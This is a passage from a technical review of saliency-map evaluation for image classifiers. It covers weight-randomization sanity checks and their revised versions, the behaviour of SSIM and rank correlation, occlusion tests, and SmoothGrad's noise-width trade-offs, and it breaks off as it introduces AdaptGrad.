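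The results prove that the new map responds to randomization, which is all the check tests, but not that the pixels left in a trained network's map are the ones that mattered. The competition would blank a random network's map even if it kept the wrong pixels for a trained one. Gupta and Arora themselves call for subtler checks that disturb the network less.

Three years later, they and three colleagues proposed further tests. Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022), in *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*, reveal an image's pixels in the order given by the map, with the rest grey, and record the probability of a class as they go. The average of this probability is the insertion score. A map is "complete", in a different sense from the property of integrated gradients, if this average is nearly as high as the probability for the full image. It is "sound" if the average is not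 much higher, so that the method cannot build a case for a class that the network rejects. They take the worst result over all classes. On 1,000 images from ten ImageNet classes, three simple maps scored as follows, with higher values better:

| Map | Insertion | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Random numbers | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.69 |
| The same bright spot at the centre of every image | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

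Gradient times input beats random numbers on all three, so its map carries some information about the prediction even though its outline remains after randomization. But the central spot, which depends on neither the network nor the image, beats gradient times input on two of the three, probably because photographers tend to put the object in the middle.

Soundness also has a loophole. Gupta and colleagues found that a method can raise its score by computing a map for the predicted class and returning it for every other class, because it then never produces evidence for a wrong answer. Guided backpropagation has the same defect, since its maps are nearly identical for every class, and the random-logit test would detect this.

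## Why noisy maps score well, and the revised randomization tests

Guided backpropagation fails the consistency check more clearly than any other common attribution method. Yet Binder and colleagues found that its maps identified the image regions a prediction depends on better than raw gradient maps did. They attributed the conflict to two weaknesses in the check. It gives noisy maps better scores than they deserve, and it penalizes maps that partly survive the randomization, even though a faithful map should.

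### The conflict with occlusion tests

An occlusion test alters the image instead of the network. If a map identifies the regions that matter, covering the highest-scoring ones should quickly lower the probability of the predicted class. Binder and colleagues chose the 30 regions of each image with the highest average attribution, each 8 or 15 pixels wide. They replaced these one by one with patches from a blurred copy of the image and tracked the probability. Blurring removes texture but keeps the colours, so the altered image looks less unnatural than one with random patches. They averaged the results over 1,000 ImageNet photographs for each of three networks (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0).

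Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation lowered the probability much faster than the raw gradient, gradient times input or integrated gradients did. Those three methods all did better than guided backpropagation on the randomization check.

The occlusion result does not show that guided backpropagation is free of its known defect, because a map that ignores the choice of class can still highlight the right regions in a photograph with one main object. Occlusion tests can also produce odd results. *Hidden Monotonicity* reports a similar measure for VGG-16, called selectivity, on which lower is better. A map of random numbers scored 3.57, better than integrated gradients at 4.84. Binder and colleagues concede that a partly blurred image is unnatural and that altering the image in other ways would give other results. They argue that an occlusion test at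 least examines the network as trained, whereas nobody would use a randomized network.

### Why noise gets a near-perfect score

Recall that SSIM compares two patches $a$ and $b$ by their means $m$, variances $v$ and covariance $v_{ab}$:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(a,b)=\frac{k_1+2m_am_b}{k_1+m_a^2+m_b^2}\times\frac{k_2+2v_{ab}}{k_2+v_a+v_b}.$$

The first factor does not contain the covariance, and its absolute value is at most 1 because $2|m_am_b|\le m_a^2+m_b^2$. If the covariance is not negative, the second factor is smallest when $v_{ab}=0$. With the means and variances fixed, the smallest possible absolute value of SSIM is therefore at most

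$$\frac{k_2}{k_2+v_a+v_b}.$$

Binder and colleagues proved this theorem. Lower scores are better, so uncorrelated maps score best, and a method that returns random numbers produces such maps on average.

The patches below each have four pixels with values between 0 and 1. The usual constants for this range are $k_1=0.0001$ and $k_2=0.0009$. Every patch has a mean of 0.5, so the first factor is 1.

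| Patch | Values | Covariance with the original | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original map | 0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 | | |
| After randomization, noise | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0 | 0.003 |
| After randomization, half the pattern lost | 0.9, 0.1, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.67 |

The noise scores almost perfectly, although its values are unrelated to either network. The last patch scores much worse, although half of its pattern disappeared when the network's weights were randomized. The covariance of random numbers is rarely exactly zero in a patch this small, but positive and negative covariances cancel over many patches.

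Noise also improves the score of a method that does use the network. If the method's maps before and after randomization have equal means, variances of 0.16 and a covariance of 0.12, their SSIM is 0.75. Adding independent noise with a variance of 0.16 to each map doubles the variances but leaves the covariance unchanged. SSIM then falls to 0.38, even though the method depends on the weights as much as before.

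Binder and colleagues think this helps the raw gradient. In deep ReLU networks, gradients vary across inputs much like random noise, a problem known as gradient shattering. Gradient times input is noisy for the same reason, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad are less noisy because they average gradients. SmoothGrad can therefore score worse than the raw gradient only because it removes noise.

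Changing the similarity measure does not help. Rank correlation is the covariance of the two sets of ranks divided by their standard deviations, so it too is zero for unrelated maps. Binder and colleagues also considered the squared distance between maps, for which higher is better. If both maps are scaled to have a mean square of 1, the expected distance is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(a-b)^2\big]=2-2\,\mathbb{E}[ab].$$

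For unrelated maps with means near zero, the score is 2, the highest value possible without negative covariance. In their experiments, the raw gradient and integrated gradients scored close to 2. Noise would produce this result, but so would a method whose maps really did change completely, so the score cannot distinguish the two.

The theorem leaves out negative covariance, which can push SSIM and rank correlation below zero, as with the GradCAM++ maps on ResNet-50.

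### What survives when only the upper layers are random

Partway through cascading randomization, the network consists of trained lower layers $\phi$ and random upper layers $g$, so $f(x)=g(\phi(x))$. If $\phi$ does not depend on a pixel, neither does $f$, whatever $g$ is. A faithful map should give that pixel a score near zero both before and after randomization.

These shared zeros can raise the similarity considerably. If 30% of the pixels score zero in both maps and the others are unrelated, the absolute rank correlation is 0.65, by the formula given earlier for MNIST. A method could get a lower similarity by giving the ignored pixels random values, but its map would be less accurate.

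Binder and colleagues looked for this effect in VGG-16. They kept the layers up to layer 12, randomized the rest with five seeds, and computed maps with layer-wise relevance propagation. Facial features, the outline of a fish and a golf flagstick stood out both before and after randomization, while a lake surface, skin and grass stayed faint. When they explained the summed activations of layer 12 without the upper layers, these uniform surfaces were already faint.

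The pictures fit the argument, but they do not show how much of the result comes from the network and how much from the method. The convolutional layers use a version of relevance propagation that gives extra weight to positive contributions. Sixt and colleagues had found that some rules of this kind make maps insensitive to the upper layers, which would produce the same pictures.

The argument also extends to pixels that $\phi$ does respond to, because strong activations tend to dominate whatever comes after them. Let $n_L$ neurons have large activations and $n_S$ neurons small ones, with every large activation at least $K$ times every small one. A neuron in the next layer adds them up with random weights drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero. If the large group contributes a positive amount, the probability that the small group contributes at least as much is at most

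$$\frac1\pi\arctan\!\left(\frac1K\sqrt{\frac{n_S}{n_L}}\right).$$

For groups of equal size and $K=10$, this probability is 3.2%. With nine times as many small activations as large ones, it is 9.3%. Binder and colleagues estimated these probabilities from the activations of three trained networks on 1,000 images and found them low. In most layers of ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, at least 30% of the activations were zero, and zero activations contribute nothing regardless of the weights.

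The bound covers a single neuron, and only the experiments suggest that the effect persists through a whole network. The bound applies to the strength of a contribution but not to its sign, which is random. A signed similarity measure can therefore fall to zero while an absolute one stays high. Binder and colleagues agree with Sundararajan and Taly that the sign should be kept.

A result about activations extends to maps only if the method gives larger scores to inputs that contribute more to a neuron. Binder and colleagues prove that gradient times input, Shapley values and one version of relevance propagation do this. The raw gradient does not, because its entries depend on the weight $w_i$, not the contribution $w_ix_i$. Gradient maps may therefore change more under randomization than maps from those three methods without being less accurate as derivatives.

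### Skip connections

Some networks, such as ResNet-34, have skip connections, which copy a layer's input past the layer and add it to the layer's output. Randomizing the layer leaves the copy intact. If the layers above are roughly linear, the class score splits into two parts,

$$\hat f(x;\theta_R)=A(x;\theta_R)+B(x),$$

where $\theta_R$ stands for the randomized weights. Only $A$ changes. Any attribution method that gives the sum of two functions the sum of their maps must then keep the map of $B$.

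Binder and colleagues randomized single layers of ResNet-34 and compared all 1,000 class scores before and after, for three images. The scores remained clearly correlated. For one convolutional layer in the last block, they also separated the relevance passing through the skip connection from the relevance passing through the layer's weights. The skip-connection relevance was almost unchanged, and although the relevance through the weights changed a great deal, it was weaker, so the full map looked much the same. This similarity was correct, since the network's output had stayed similar too.

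This defence applies to the randomization of one layer at a time. Cascading randomization starts with the final classifier. In later experiments on ResNet-18 and VGG-16, that step alone reduced accuracy to about 0.1%, which is chance level for 1,000 classes, even though it left the features in the lower layers intact.

Binder and colleagues do not calculate how much of a faithful map should survive randomization, so their argument can't show whether a score of, say, 0.3 indicates a fault in the method. They accept that changing the weights should change the explanation. They conclude that the score can show whether randomization has any effect on a method's maps, but can't rank two methods whose maps both change. They called the check "often overestimated" in the preprint's abstract, and wrote in the published version that it "can be overinterpreted".

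They suggest leaving out pixels the network does not respond to, or removing the part of the map that passes through skip connections. Both changes are hard to define in general, and the second would have to differ between architectures.

### Averaging out the noise

In *Sanity Checks Revisited*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) proposed two other repairs, Smooth MPRT and Efficient MPRT. MPRT, or Model Parameter Randomisation Test, is their name for the weight-randomization check. The same four researchers tested both repairs in detail in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024).

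Smooth MPRT removes noise from the maps before comparing them:

1. Make $N$ copies of the image and add random noise to each.
2. Compute the trained network's map of every copy and average the maps.
3. Randomize some of the layers, compute maps of the same copies and average these too.
4. Measure the similarity of the two averages:

$$s\Big(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}A(f,x+\varepsilon_i),\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}A(\tilde f,x+\varepsilon_i)\Big).$$

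Each average is a SmoothGrad map, so applying Smooth MPRT to the raw gradient is the same as applying the ordinary check to SmoothGrad, given the same noise and layer order.

Hedström and colleagues compared $N=50$ with $N=1$ for seven methods on 1,000 ImageNet images. With 50 copies, SSIM rose strongly for gradient-based methods and barely changed for guided backpropagation and relevance propagation with the $z^+$ rule. This confirms that noise had been improving the gradient methods' scores. But the largest gap between any two methods fell only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Averaging closed roughly a tenth of this gap, so either it leaves much of the noise in place or most of the gap has another cause.

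Increasing the number of copies beyond 50, even to 300, changed the results little. The test needs about 50 times as many maps as the ordinary check, and someone has to choose the noise level. It also cannot properly distinguish the raw gradient from SmoothGrad, since it smooths both. More fundamentally, Hedström and colleagues point out that noise is part of some methods' output, so a person who uses the raw gradient sees the noisy map, not the averaged map that was scored.

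### Measuring complexity instead of similarity

Efficient MPRT does not compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It assumes that a network with random weights has less to explain, so a faithful map of it should look more disordered. The procedure is:

1. Compute the trained network's map and sort its values into 100 bins. Let $p_i$ be the share of pixels in bin $i$.
2. Calculate the entropy of the map, $\xi=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$, which is low if most pixels fall into a few bins and high if they are spread evenly.
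3. Randomize the entire network and calculate the entropy $\hat\xi$ of the new map in the same way.
4. Report the relative rise, $(\hat\xi-\xi)/\xi$. Higher is better.

Suppose each map has eight pixels, sorted by value into four bins. If the trained network's map has six pixels in one bin and one in each of two others, its entropy is 0.74. If the randomized network's map has two pixels in every bin, its entropy is 1.39, and the score is 0.88. A method that returns random numbers has about the same entropy for both networks and scores close to 0, so noise alone no longer produces a high score. The calculation needs only two maps per image and keeps the signs of the attributions.

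Hedström and colleagues tested ten methods and a random control on VGG-16 and ResNet-18 with ImageNet photographs, and on LeNet, a small network, with MNIST and Fashion MNIST. No method was best in every setting, and none reached the entropy of pure noise after randomization. The random control ranked lower than it did on the original check, but relevance propagation, GradCAM or SmoothGrad scored slightly below it in some settings. Guided backpropagation ranked above the raw gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the 2018 result.

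That reversal is weak evidence for guided backpropagation, because entropy does not depend on where pixels lie. If randomization moved every highlighted pixel from a dog to the grass behind it, the histogram and entropy would stay the same and the score would be 0, even though the map had changed completely. A map could also keep the outline of the dog and still score well because its values had spread over more histogram bins. The score measures a change in the distribution of values, which is only weakly related to how much the map depends on the weights.

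The result also depends on the number of bins, and Hedström and colleagues found that standard rules for choosing that number gave inconsistent results. They add that the size of the object in the picture may affect the score.

### Randomizing from the input upward

Binder and colleagues and Hedström and colleagues both consider randomizing the layers in the opposite order, from input to output. This destroys the strong activations at the first step instead of leaving them for the upper layers to pass on. Hedström and colleagues compared the two orders on VGG-16 and ResNet-18. Accuracy fell to chance at the first step either way, but SSIM dropped faster with the input-to-output order, and all the methods scored better. Even guided backpropagation and the $z^+$ rule now seemed to depend on the weights. The ranking of the methods changed only slightly.

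The new order is fairer to methods whose maps follow strong activations, but it hides guided backpropagation's main defect, which is that its map hardly depends on the upper layers. Randomizing the lower layers first changes the map, so later steps in the cascade can't reveal this defect. Efficient MPRT has the same limitation because it compares only the trained network and the fully randomized one.

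Hedström and colleagues also scaled the maps differently, using a method that Binder and colleagues had proposed. The 2018 study divided each map by an extreme value. For normally distributed scores, the largest value grows with the number of pixels, and one unusual pixel can set the scale for the whole map. The newer method divides by the square root of the mean squared score, which is more stable and leaves zero, the value for "no contribution", unchanged.

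### Are the revised tests more reliable?

Hedström and colleagues measured the reliability of the three tests by disturbing the images or the network weights. A reliable test should give similar scores and the same ranking of methods after a minor disturbance, and different scores and a different ranking after a severe one. They combined these four requirements into a reliability score from 0 to 1 and calculated it for four groups of methods on each of four combinations of dataset and network.

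The original test was never the most reliable of the three in any of the 16 settings. Efficient MPRT came first in nine and Smooth MPRT in seven. Averaging the published scores over the groups shows where the gains came from:

| Test | MNIST and Fashion MNIST | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original MPRT | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Smooth MPRT | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Efficient MPRT | 0.67 | 0.62 |

Efficient MPRT scores clearly higher than the original MPRT on small greyscale images but no higher on photographs. Many of the differences in individual settings are within one standard deviation. The score also measures only whether a test behaves consistently, and a test could consistently rank the wrong methods highest.

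Every method's maps changed to some degree under randomization, so Hedström and colleagues conclude that all the methods pass the check as a yes-or-no test. Binder and colleagues still consider only this use of the check valid, but no method failed it here, not even guided backpropagation. To reject a method, researchers need to know how much similarity to expect after randomization, and neither revised test provides that.

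### How two 2026 papers report the check

*Hidden Monotonicity* cites the criticism by Binder and colleagues and uses the check only as a "complementary diagnostic tool". It rewrites a ReLU network as the difference of two networks with non-negative weights. One of its methods, SplitLRP, applies relevance propagation to these two networks. SplitLRP had the scores near 1 on signed rank correlation and HOGs reported earlier, but its SSIM was only 0.45 to 0.56.

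A likely cause of the rank correlation of 1.00 is the convergence that Sixt and colleagues proved for long products of non-negative matrices, since SplitLRP uses non-negative weights throughout. Neither criticism by Binder and colleagues explains it, because noise lowers the score and a faithful map should only partly survive randomization. The lower SSIM may reflect a change in scale rather than in pattern. If the maps are not rescaled before comparison, multiplying one by 0.41 reduces SSIM to about 0.50 but leaves its ranking and HOG correlation unchanged.

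The paper's other two methods, SplitCAM and SplitGrad, scored lower than all the baseline methods, especially on rank correlation and SSIM. *Hidden Monotonicity* presents this as proof of their "exceptionally strong dependence on the learned weights". Binder and colleagues warn against this kind of ranking, because a noisier map would also have scored low.

*Playing the network backward* avoids partial randomization in its main table. Its reason for leaving out SSIM is that image structure and activation strengths can keep such scores high. That objection applies equally to the two measures it keeps, and absolute rank correlation favours noise just as SSIM does. Here are some of its results for VGG-16:

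| Method | Absolute rank correlation | HOGs |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.013 | 0.009 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.084 | 0.101 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.207 | 0.348 |
| Relevance propagation (LRP-ε) | 0.341 | 0.457 |
| The paper's own method, basic version | 0.299 | 0.535 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.075 | 0.868 |

KernelSHAP hides groups of neighbouring pixels and records how the prediction changes, without using gradients. An algorithm draws the groups along edges in the image, so the same outlines appear in the map for any network. This explains the high HOG score. On ResNet-50, hiding pixels no longer affected the randomized network's output, so KernelSHAP returned a constant map. The paper records the similarity as 0 by convention and does not count it among the best results.

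The paper also reports unfavourable results for its own method. On the vision transformer ViT-B/16, the basic version had a rank correlation of 0.454, the highest of all the methods. However, the randomization left out the weights that compute the queries, keys and values in the attention layers. The method passes all its attributions through the values, which may explain some of the similarity.

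The randomization results also conflict with the occlusion tests again. On VGG-16, LRP-ε kept the highest rank correlation after randomization but was the best method on pixel flipping, an occlusion test that removes the highest-scoring pixels. On ViT-B/16, the raw gradient's rank correlation was almost exactly zero, but it came last on all three occlusion tests in the paper's main comparison.

*Playing the network backward* adds a measure that looks behind the map. It treats an attribution as the result of many paths from the output back to the input, each with a probability $\Pi(\zeta)$, and compares the paths of two networks $A$ and $B$ using the Hellinger distance:

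$$H=\sqrt{1-\sum_\zeta\sqrt{\Pi_A(\zeta)\,\Pi_B(\zeta)}}.$$

The distance is 0 if the two networks use the same paths equally often and 1 if they share none. If all the credit reaches a pixel through one neuron in the trained network and through a different neuron in the randomized one, the distance is 1 even if the pixel gets the same score in both maps. In the experiments, the distance rose sharply as soon as the first layer was randomized and stayed high, even for methods whose maps remained similar.

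This locates the problem in the step that turns the calculation into a map, but according to the paper, such a map remains inadequate for debugging a model. A large distance is also easy to obtain. On VGG-16, one version of the measure gave 1.000 for any two different photographs in the same trained network, even when both belonged to the same class, so a randomized network could not score higher.

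## How far SmoothGrad moves a map from the raw gradient

Smoothing is meant to change the raw gradient, so some gap between the raw and smoothed maps is expected. But Zhou and colleagues point out that a smoothed gradient does not necessarily represent the original one. To judge a new smoothing method, researchers need to know how large a gap ordinary smoothing produces, because only the excess over that gap can be abnormal.

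### The gradient of a blurred model

As the number of noisy copies grows, SmoothGrad approaches an average over all possible noise $z$ of width $\sigma$. The average and the derivative can change places, even in a ReLU network, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[\nabla f_c(x+z)\big]=\nabla f_{c,\sigma}(x),\qquad f_{c,\sigma}(x)=\mathbb{E}_z\big[f_c(x+z)\big].$$

The function $f_{c,\sigma}$ is the class score convolved with a Gaussian, so its value at each point is a weighted average of the scores around that point, much as a blur filter averages the pixels of a photograph. SmoothGrad's signed map is therefore the exact gradient of the blurred model, not of the model that made the prediction.

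The smoothed and raw gradients are equal for linear and quadratic functions. A linear function has the same slope everywhere. A quadratic function's slope changes at a constant rate, so the changes caused by noise in opposite directions cancel. The two gradients differ only where the slope changes unevenly around the input, as it does near the kinks of a ReLU network.

*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari et al., 2021) proves that entry $i$ of the SmoothGrad map equals the covariance between the score and feature $i$ over the noisy copies, divided by $\sigma^2$. These entries are also the weights of the linear model that best fits the copies' scores by least squares. Fitting such a model is a simplified version of LIME, which explains a prediction by altering the input many times. SmoothGrad therefore gives the slope of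 the best linear fit around the input, whereas the raw gradient gives the slope at the input itself.

### A function with one kink

For $f(x)=|x|=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, the raw gradient at $x=0.1$ is 1. SmoothGrad averages the gradients at $N$ copies of the input, each with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. Some copies fall below zero, where the gradient is −1, so the average has expected value $\mu=2\Phi(0.1/\sigma)-1$ and standard error $\sqrt{(1-\mu^2)/N}$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

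| Noise width $\sigma$ | Expected SmoothGrad | Gap from the raw gradient | Standard error, 50 samples | Standard error, 800 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.954 | 0.046 | 0.042 | 0.011 |
| 0.1 | 0.683 | 0.317 | 0.103 | 0.026 |
| 0.2 | 0.383 | 0.617 | 0.131 | 0.033 |
| 0.5 | 0.159 | 0.841 | 0.140 | 0.035 |

Using 16 times as many samples cuts the sampling error to a quarter but does not change the gap in the third column. At $\sigma=0.05$, the gap is about equal to the sampling error with 50 samples, so the two cannot be distinguished from a single run. At $\sigma=0.2$, nearly all of the deviation comes from the noise width.

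The gap can also change which feature ranks highest. For $f(x_1,x_2)=3|x_1|+2x_2$ at $(0.1,1)$, the raw gradient is $(3,2)$, but SmoothGrad with $\sigma=0.2$ gives about $(1.15,2)$. The raw gradient correctly ranks $x_1$ first for $f$, while SmoothGrad correctly ranks $x_2$ first for the Gaussian-smoothed version of $f$.

None of this holds if someone takes absolute values before averaging. In the $|x|$ example, every copy contributes 1, so the average is 1 at every point and for every $\sigma$, but the blurred model's gradient at $x=0$ is 0. With more than one feature, the averaged absolute values may not be the gradient of any function. For $f=x_1x_2$ they are $h(x_2)$ and $h(x_1)$, where $h(t)=\mathbb{E}|t+z|$. In a gradient, the first entry changes with $x_2$ at the same rate as the second changes with $x_1$, but here the rates differ unless $x_1=x_2$. Taking the absolute value after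 averaging loses only the sign. Anyone comparing unsigned SmoothGrad maps should therefore state the order of the two steps.

### How many samples are enough

Agarwal and colleagues bound the sampling error for a function whose gradient never exceeds $M$ in length. For $d$ features, the map lies within a distance $\epsilon$ of its limit with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

$$N\ge C\Big(\frac{M}{\epsilon}\Big)^2\ln\frac{d}{\delta}.$$

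The error follows the $1/\sqrt N$ rule given earlier, and the number of features matters much less than the precision required. Going from 15 features to the 150,528 values of a typical colour photograph multiplies the logarithm by only 2.6 at $\delta=0.05$, although $M$ may also be larger for an image network. Agarwal and colleagues leave the constant $C$ unspecified, so the bound shows how the error scales but not how many samples a real network needs.

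In these experiments, SmoothGrad and the linear fit agreed after about 100 samples, and the maps of neighbouring inputs settled after about 200. Both took fewer samples when $\sigma$ was smaller, which matches the table above. But these networks had two layers of ten smooth units and at most 15 input features, so the counts are a poor guide to the number of samples needed for photographs.

For photographs, *SmoothGrad* judged by eye that larger samples brought diminishing returns. *SAM* (Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) measured the effect on 1,735 ImageNet images by comparing maps from 50 samples, the usual default, with maps from 100 to 800. The similarity was close to 1 for "robust" networks, which are trained to resist small adversarial changes to the image, and consistently lower for ordinary networks. In one example, the maps of an ordinary ResNet-50 looked stable, but the pixel-by-pixel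 difference between 50 and 800 samples was over five times as large as for the robust version.

A map that looks stable can therefore still have enough sampling error to affect a numerical comparison. Running SmoothGrad twice on the same network and image, with fresh noise each time, gives a direct estimate of this error. If SmoothGrad and a new method differ by only that much, sampling error alone could explain the difference. In the constant-shift test, using the same noise for both maps avoids this error.

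Some recent methods are designed to avoid SmoothGrad's repeated sampling. *Smoothed Differentiation Efficiently Mitigates Shattered Gradients in Explanations* (Hill, McKee and colleagues, 2025) introduces SmoothDiff, which breaks the expected gradient into expected derivatives across the network and smooths only the nonlinear steps that make gradients erratic. The paper reports that SmoothDiff is more than 100 times faster than SmoothGrad. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) also replaces repeated noisy evaluations, using a formula that softens the on-off switching of units.

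A sampling-free method that works layer by layer can introduce an error, because a product of averages generally differs from the average of a product. Suppose two ReLUs in a row receive the same signal, and noise leaves both active 69% of the time. SmoothGrad's average gradient is 0.69, but multiplying the two separate averages gives 0.48. The sampling-free method may therefore differ from SmoothGrad however many samples SmoothGrad uses. Its result also still depends on the noise width, because the target is still a blurred model.

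### What the noise width filters out

A sine wave shows what blurring removes. For $f(x)=\sin(\omega x)$, the raw gradient is $\omega\cos(\omega x)$, and SmoothGrad approaches

$$\omega\,e^{-\sigma^2\omega^2/2}\cos(\omega x).$$

Differentiation multiplies each wave by its frequency $\omega$, which amplifies rapid fluctuations, and noise then suppresses them. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, 2025) describes the combination as a band-pass filter, which favours a middle range of frequencies. In the formula above, the most favoured frequency is $1/\sigma$. Frequency here means how quickly the score changes as pixel values change, not how fine the details in the picture are.

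With $\sigma=0.01$, SmoothGrad multiplies the gradient of the tiny ripple in the earlier example, $0.001\sin(1000x)$, by $e^{-50}$, which is practically zero. Whether this is an improvement depends on the purpose. The ripple is irrelevant to almost any prediction, but it is a real property of the network, and the raw gradient includes it without sampling error.

Mehrpanah and colleagues apply the same filter to a variant that squares each gradient before averaging, but there the formula fails. For the sine wave, the average square is

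$$\frac{\omega^2}{2}\big(1+e^{-2\sigma^2\omega^2}\cos(2\omega x)\big),$$

which approaches $\omega^2/2$ as the noise widens, whereas a low-pass filter would send it to zero for high frequencies. The average of a square is the square of the average plus the variance, so squaring keeps exactly the fluctuation that signed averaging removes.

They also warn, independently of that formula, that different widths can give contradictory maps of the same prediction, which tempts people to choose the width whose map looks right. They propose setting $\sigma$ by a fixed rule or averaging the squared maps over many widths. Either makes the choice reproducible, though not necessarily better. In a deletion test on ImageNet, where lower is better, squared SmoothGrad scored 0.157 with the original rule of thumb, 0.187 with the new rule and 0.169 with the average over widths.

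*SmoothGrad* recommends noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values and notes that the best level varies from image to image. Bansal and colleagues compared maps at $\sigma=0.2$ with maps at 0.1 and 0.3 and found large differences for ordinary networks. The average rank correlation between maps was 2.5 times as high for the robust GoogLeNet as for the ordinary one. Some of the difference between maps must be sampling error, since maps made with separate noise differ even at the same $\sigma$. In their example, the ordinary network's maps grew noisier as $\sigma$ rose, as expected from the kink table for a fixed number of samples.

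### The gap depends on the network

How far SmoothGrad moves a map also depends on how sharply the network's slope changes. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, define the "explanation gap" as the squared distance between the gradients of the original and the blurred model, summed over the data. They estimate it from the average spatial frequency of the map, which is high for grainy maps and low for smooth ones. These are their averages over 1,000 images:

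| Network | Raw gradient | SmoothGrad | Reported gap as a share of the raw value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network with ReLU | 0.390 | 0.286 | 27% |
| The same design with a smoothed ReLU | 0.202 | 0.196 | 2% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.263 | 0.247 | 6% |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.222 | 0.221 | 0.5% |

Smoothing the kinks in the activation function before training cut this measure of graininess by about half, and SmoothGrad then lowered it only slightly further. A comparison of vision transformers with and without ReLU suggested that their small gaps are due more to the architecture than to the activation function. A gap that is ordinary on one network could be suspicious on another, so no single threshold suits both.

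The estimate can miss large changes because shifting or rotating a map leaves its spatial frequency the same. Mehrpanah and colleagues count this as an advantage, but for an attribution map it is a weakness, because the highlights can move to another object without producing a gap. The entropy in Efficient MPRT has the same weakness. The 0.5% for ViT-B/16 shows that SmoothGrad's maps are about as grainy as the raw ones, but the two may highlight different pixels.

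### Stability against closeness to the raw gradient

Wider noise has a benefit that may justify the gap. Ye and Farnia (2025), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, study how much a map depends on the accidents of training. They measure instability by changing one training example and finding the largest expected change in a map's distance from the average map over all possible training sets. Their upper bound for SmoothGrad is their bound for the raw gradient multiplied by

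$$\Big(\frac{\kappa}{\sigma}\Big)^{1/(\beta c+1)}.$$

Here $\kappa$ depends on the depth of the network and the size of its weights, $\beta$ limits how sharply the slope of the training loss can change, and $c$ sets the size of the training steps. The paper's introduction gives the improvement as a factor of $1/\sigma$, but the theorem supports that only when $\beta c$ is close to 0. With $\beta c=1$, doubling $\sigma$ lowers the bound by 29% instead of 50%. If the noise is so narrow that $\sigma<\kappa$, the factor exceeds 1 and the theorem does not guarantee any improvement. In a five-layer network whose weight matrices all have a norm limit of 1, $\kappa$ is 0.25.

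They also bound the distance between the SmoothGrad map and the raw gradient, which they call the fidelity error:

$$\text{fidelity error}\le\Lambda\,\sigma\sqrt m,$$

where $m$ is the number of features and $\Lambda$ again depends on the weights. The proof assumes an activation function whose slope changes gradually, so it does not cover ReLU. The kink example breaks the bound. For $|x|$ written as a two-layer network, $\Lambda$ is about 2.83, so at $\sigma=0.1$ the gap should be at most 0.28, but the table shows 0.317. Closer to the kink, the gap approaches 1 however narrow the noise.

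Both results are upper limits, which can rise or fall without the error doing the same, so the evidence for the trade-off comes from the measurements. Ye and Farnia trained pairs of networks on separate halves of the data and compared their maps. As $\sigma$ increased, the distance between the two networks' maps fell steadily, and the distance from the unsmoothed maps rose. The first distance can fall simply because smoothing shrinks the entries of a map, as in the kink table, and two maps full of tiny numbers are close together whatever their patterns.

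This objection applies less to SSIM and to the overlap between the 500 highest-scoring pixels in each map. Overlap is the number of shared pixels divided by the number that appear in either set. Ye and Farnia report both measures for 512 ImageNet images, with noise of 15% of the pixel range and 100 samples.

| What differs between the two networks | SSIM, raw gradient | SSIM, SmoothGrad | Overlap, raw gradient | Overlap, SmoothGrad |
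|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training images (ResNet-50) | 0.163 | 0.227 | 0.061 | 0.122 |
| Training recipe (ResNet-50) | 0.150 | 0.179 | 0.050 | 0.092 |
| Architecture (ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-T) | 0.102 | 0.167 | 0.035 | 0.079 |
| Architecture (Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T) | 0.201 | 0.201 | 0.047 | 0.100 |

In the first row, the overlap corresponds to roughly 57 shared pixels out of 500 for the raw gradient and 109 for SmoothGrad, compared with about 5 expected by chance. Smoothing nearly doubles the agreement, but most of the top pixels still differ between two networks that learned the same task. On these two measures, the benefit peaked at a suitable width.

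Ye and Farnia suggest choosing the width to suit the map's purpose. Someone debugging a misclassification needs a map close to the gradient of the network that made it, while a researcher looking for signs of anaemia in retinal images wants a pattern that would still appear if the network were retrained.

Bansal and colleagues warn that smoothing can also make two quite different classifiers seem alike. They compared the SmoothGrad maps of an ordinary ResNet-50 with the raw gradients of its robust counterpart, and SSIM rose to about 1.4 times its starting value as they increased the number of samples. Part of the rise probably comes from the measure, since noise lowers SSIM. But the blurred model may really be more like the robust network, which changes less under small perturbations.

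The same effect is relevant to the consistency check, where SmoothGrad's rank correlations after randomization are slightly higher, as one would expect from smoothing. Ye and Farnia leave the effect of $\sigma$ on these checks to future work. Until someone measures it, a new smoothing method could score worse than SmoothGrad only because it uses wider noise. A fair comparison therefore gives both methods the same noise width and number of samples where possible. This is harder with methods that set the width automatically, such as *AdaptGrad* (2024).

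## AdaptGrad checked against the raw gradient and SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad adds noise of the same width to every pixel, even one that is already completely dark. AdaptGrad gives each pixel its own width so that noisy copies of an image contain few impossible brightness values. Linjiang Zhou and four colleagues presented the method in *AdaptGrad* at NeurIPS 2025. Their first version, from October 2024, was titled *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation*.

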